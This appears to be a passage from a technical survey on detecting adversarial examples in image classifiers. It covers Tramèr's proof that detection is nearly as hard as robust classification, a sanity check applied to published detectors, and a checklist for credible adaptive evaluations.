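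One of the ten was the main detector in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. It looks for unusual activity in the directions along which clean images vary least, and doesn't use the output distribution. When Hendrycks and Gimpel searched for adversarial images that looked typical by this measure, they failed on every handwritten digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which suggested stronger protection than the output score had given. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between clean and adversarial digits to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in clean digits and slightly brighter in typical adversarial examples. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. The earlier attacks had therefore failed more because of the search method than because of the detector.

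Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might bypass all their detectors, and that the output score could "already be bypassed". They suggested combining several imperfect detectors, so that an attacker would have to change the input more conspicuously to evade them all. Warren He and colleagues later found that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one.

These results don't prove that the underlying ideas are useless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen defences, says that some versions of their techniques may improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this needs to support the claim with a strong adaptive test.

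### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, although that classifier may be far too slow to use. Detecting an attack is therefore closer in difficulty to recovering the right label than it seems.

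Here "detector" means a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the right label. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The new classifier handles a possibly altered input $\hat x$ as follows:

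1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search must find an input that the detector accepts, because $x$ is one and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. If the search finds another input $x'$ first, $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A robust detector that accepts $x'$ must give it the right label, so the classifier is right on every input for which the detector was robust.

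Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for attacks of size up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the point halfway between the original and the altered input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it labels the altered input incorrectly, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the input. On clean data, the detector's accuracy may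 fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

These constructions are impractical because of the search they require. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 4/255, each value has up to nine possible settings, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images to check.

### Using the theorem to check a claim

The classifier matters even though no one can run it, because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but it does not do as well on new ones. Nobody knows how to get a much more robust classifier just by using more computation. A detector that implies such a classifier should therefore be treated with the same scepticism as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification.

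A detector's reported results imply a classifier whose accuracy at half the attack budget is at least 1 minus the sum of the original classifier's error rate on clean data, the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed. If all three rates are 5% for a CIFAR-10 system at a budget of 8/255, the implied classifier has at least 85% accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79%, so the attacks used to test the detector were probably too weak.

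Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, including several of the kinds described earlier. The results of 12 implied a classifier better than any then available.

| Detector | Data and detection budget | Accuracy implied at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits, $L_2$ 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
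| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |

The last comparison is rough, because Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simpler Tiny ImageNet.

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but the calculation assumes their detection rates hold for every attack within the budget. A reader might interpret a claim that a detector is "robust" the same way. Results from adaptive tests can also fail the check. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported good detection of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits with $L_2$ changes of up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that this is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With a budget that large, an attacker could often replace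 one digit with another, and no detector could do well.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets doubled, these accuracies fell to 33% and 32%.

The check can't show that a particular detector fails, because a real breakthrough would also look suspicious. It doesn't work on a paper that reports only an AUROC, because the calculation needs error rates at a fixed threshold. It also needs a measure of change that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the combined size of two changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual image distances satisfy this, but the size of an adversarial patch, measured as the number of adjacent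 altered pixels, does not.

The equivalence also does not extend to every kind of model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output.

### A checklist for a credible test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles and a checklist that many later papers follow. Five requirements matter most for a detector based on an output score.

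1. **The attacker targets the whole system.** This includes the classifier, the detector, and any filter or second check. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. A detector that fails against the first has already failed, and success against the first says little about the third.
2. **The attack demonstrably moves the score.** If an attack meant to lower the suspicion score leaves it unchanged, the likeliest explanation is that the attack doesn't work.
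3. **The tester fixes the budget and the false alarm rate in advance.** *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of a defence that claims robustness to white-box attacks with an $L_2$ change below 1.5. Anyone who wants to refute the claim then knows which attacks count. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
4. **The tester tries several attacks.** They should differ in kind, and an image should count as protected only if every attack on it fails.
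5. **The tester reports how many attacks succeeded.** Success means that the label was wrong and the detector accepted the input. *Learning to Verify* (2026) asks for attack success rates so that readers don't credit a detector with what is really the weakness of the attack.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test whether an attack is strong enough in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They slightly modify the defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any conclusion about the original network. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. A simpler check is whether the attack succeeds more often when the budget is raised. An adaptive attack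 should also do better than random search.

Answering every item on a checklist doesn't guarantee a good test. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the 2019 checklist and cites the Carlini-Wagner attack as one of its adaptive attacks. This is reasonable because the defence has no detector, so an attack on the classifier is an attack on the whole system. Against an impurity detector, the Carlini-Wagner attack would be inadequate unless it also took impurity into account.

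*GraphRectify* (2026), a study of transferring detectors from one network to another, tests them fairly carefully. Its four attacks (FGSM, PGD and variants of two stronger methods) all try to fool the classifier and the detector together. It tests every detector on the same images with the same random starting points, so luck in the attack can't explain the differences between detectors. But all four attacks follow gradients and use a single budget, so the test could miss a weakness to gradient-free attacks.

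### Three adaptive tests against the checklist

The adaptive tests of DistriBlock, AMDS and the consistency score meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Requirement | DistriBlock (speech) | AMDS (network traffic) | Consistency score (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the whole system | The scores, but not the filter added afterwards | The classifiers and the combined score | The classifier and the score |
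| Moves the score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed budget and false alarm rate | No fixed noise limit; threshold set using attacks | Threshold tuned for 10% false alarms | Fixed budgets, but only AUROCs reported |
| Several attacks | Variants of one attack | Two | One objective, with different weights |
| Reports successes | Yes, nearly all reached the target text | Yes, 4.2% at most | Yes, 6% to 86% with the penalty |

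By these standards, DistriBlock's test is strong evidence against its scores but weak evidence for its filter, and the AMDS test is uninformative.

Kalita and Singh give the clearest account of the trade-off between fooling the classifier and keeping the score normal. Even with the heaviest penalty, their consistency score separated wrong from right labels among the attacked images with an AUROC of 0.86 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.82 at 8/255. The few attacks that changed the label were therefore usually less stable than those that failed. Kalita and Singh do not report how many of the successful attacks would have passed a threshold set on clean images.
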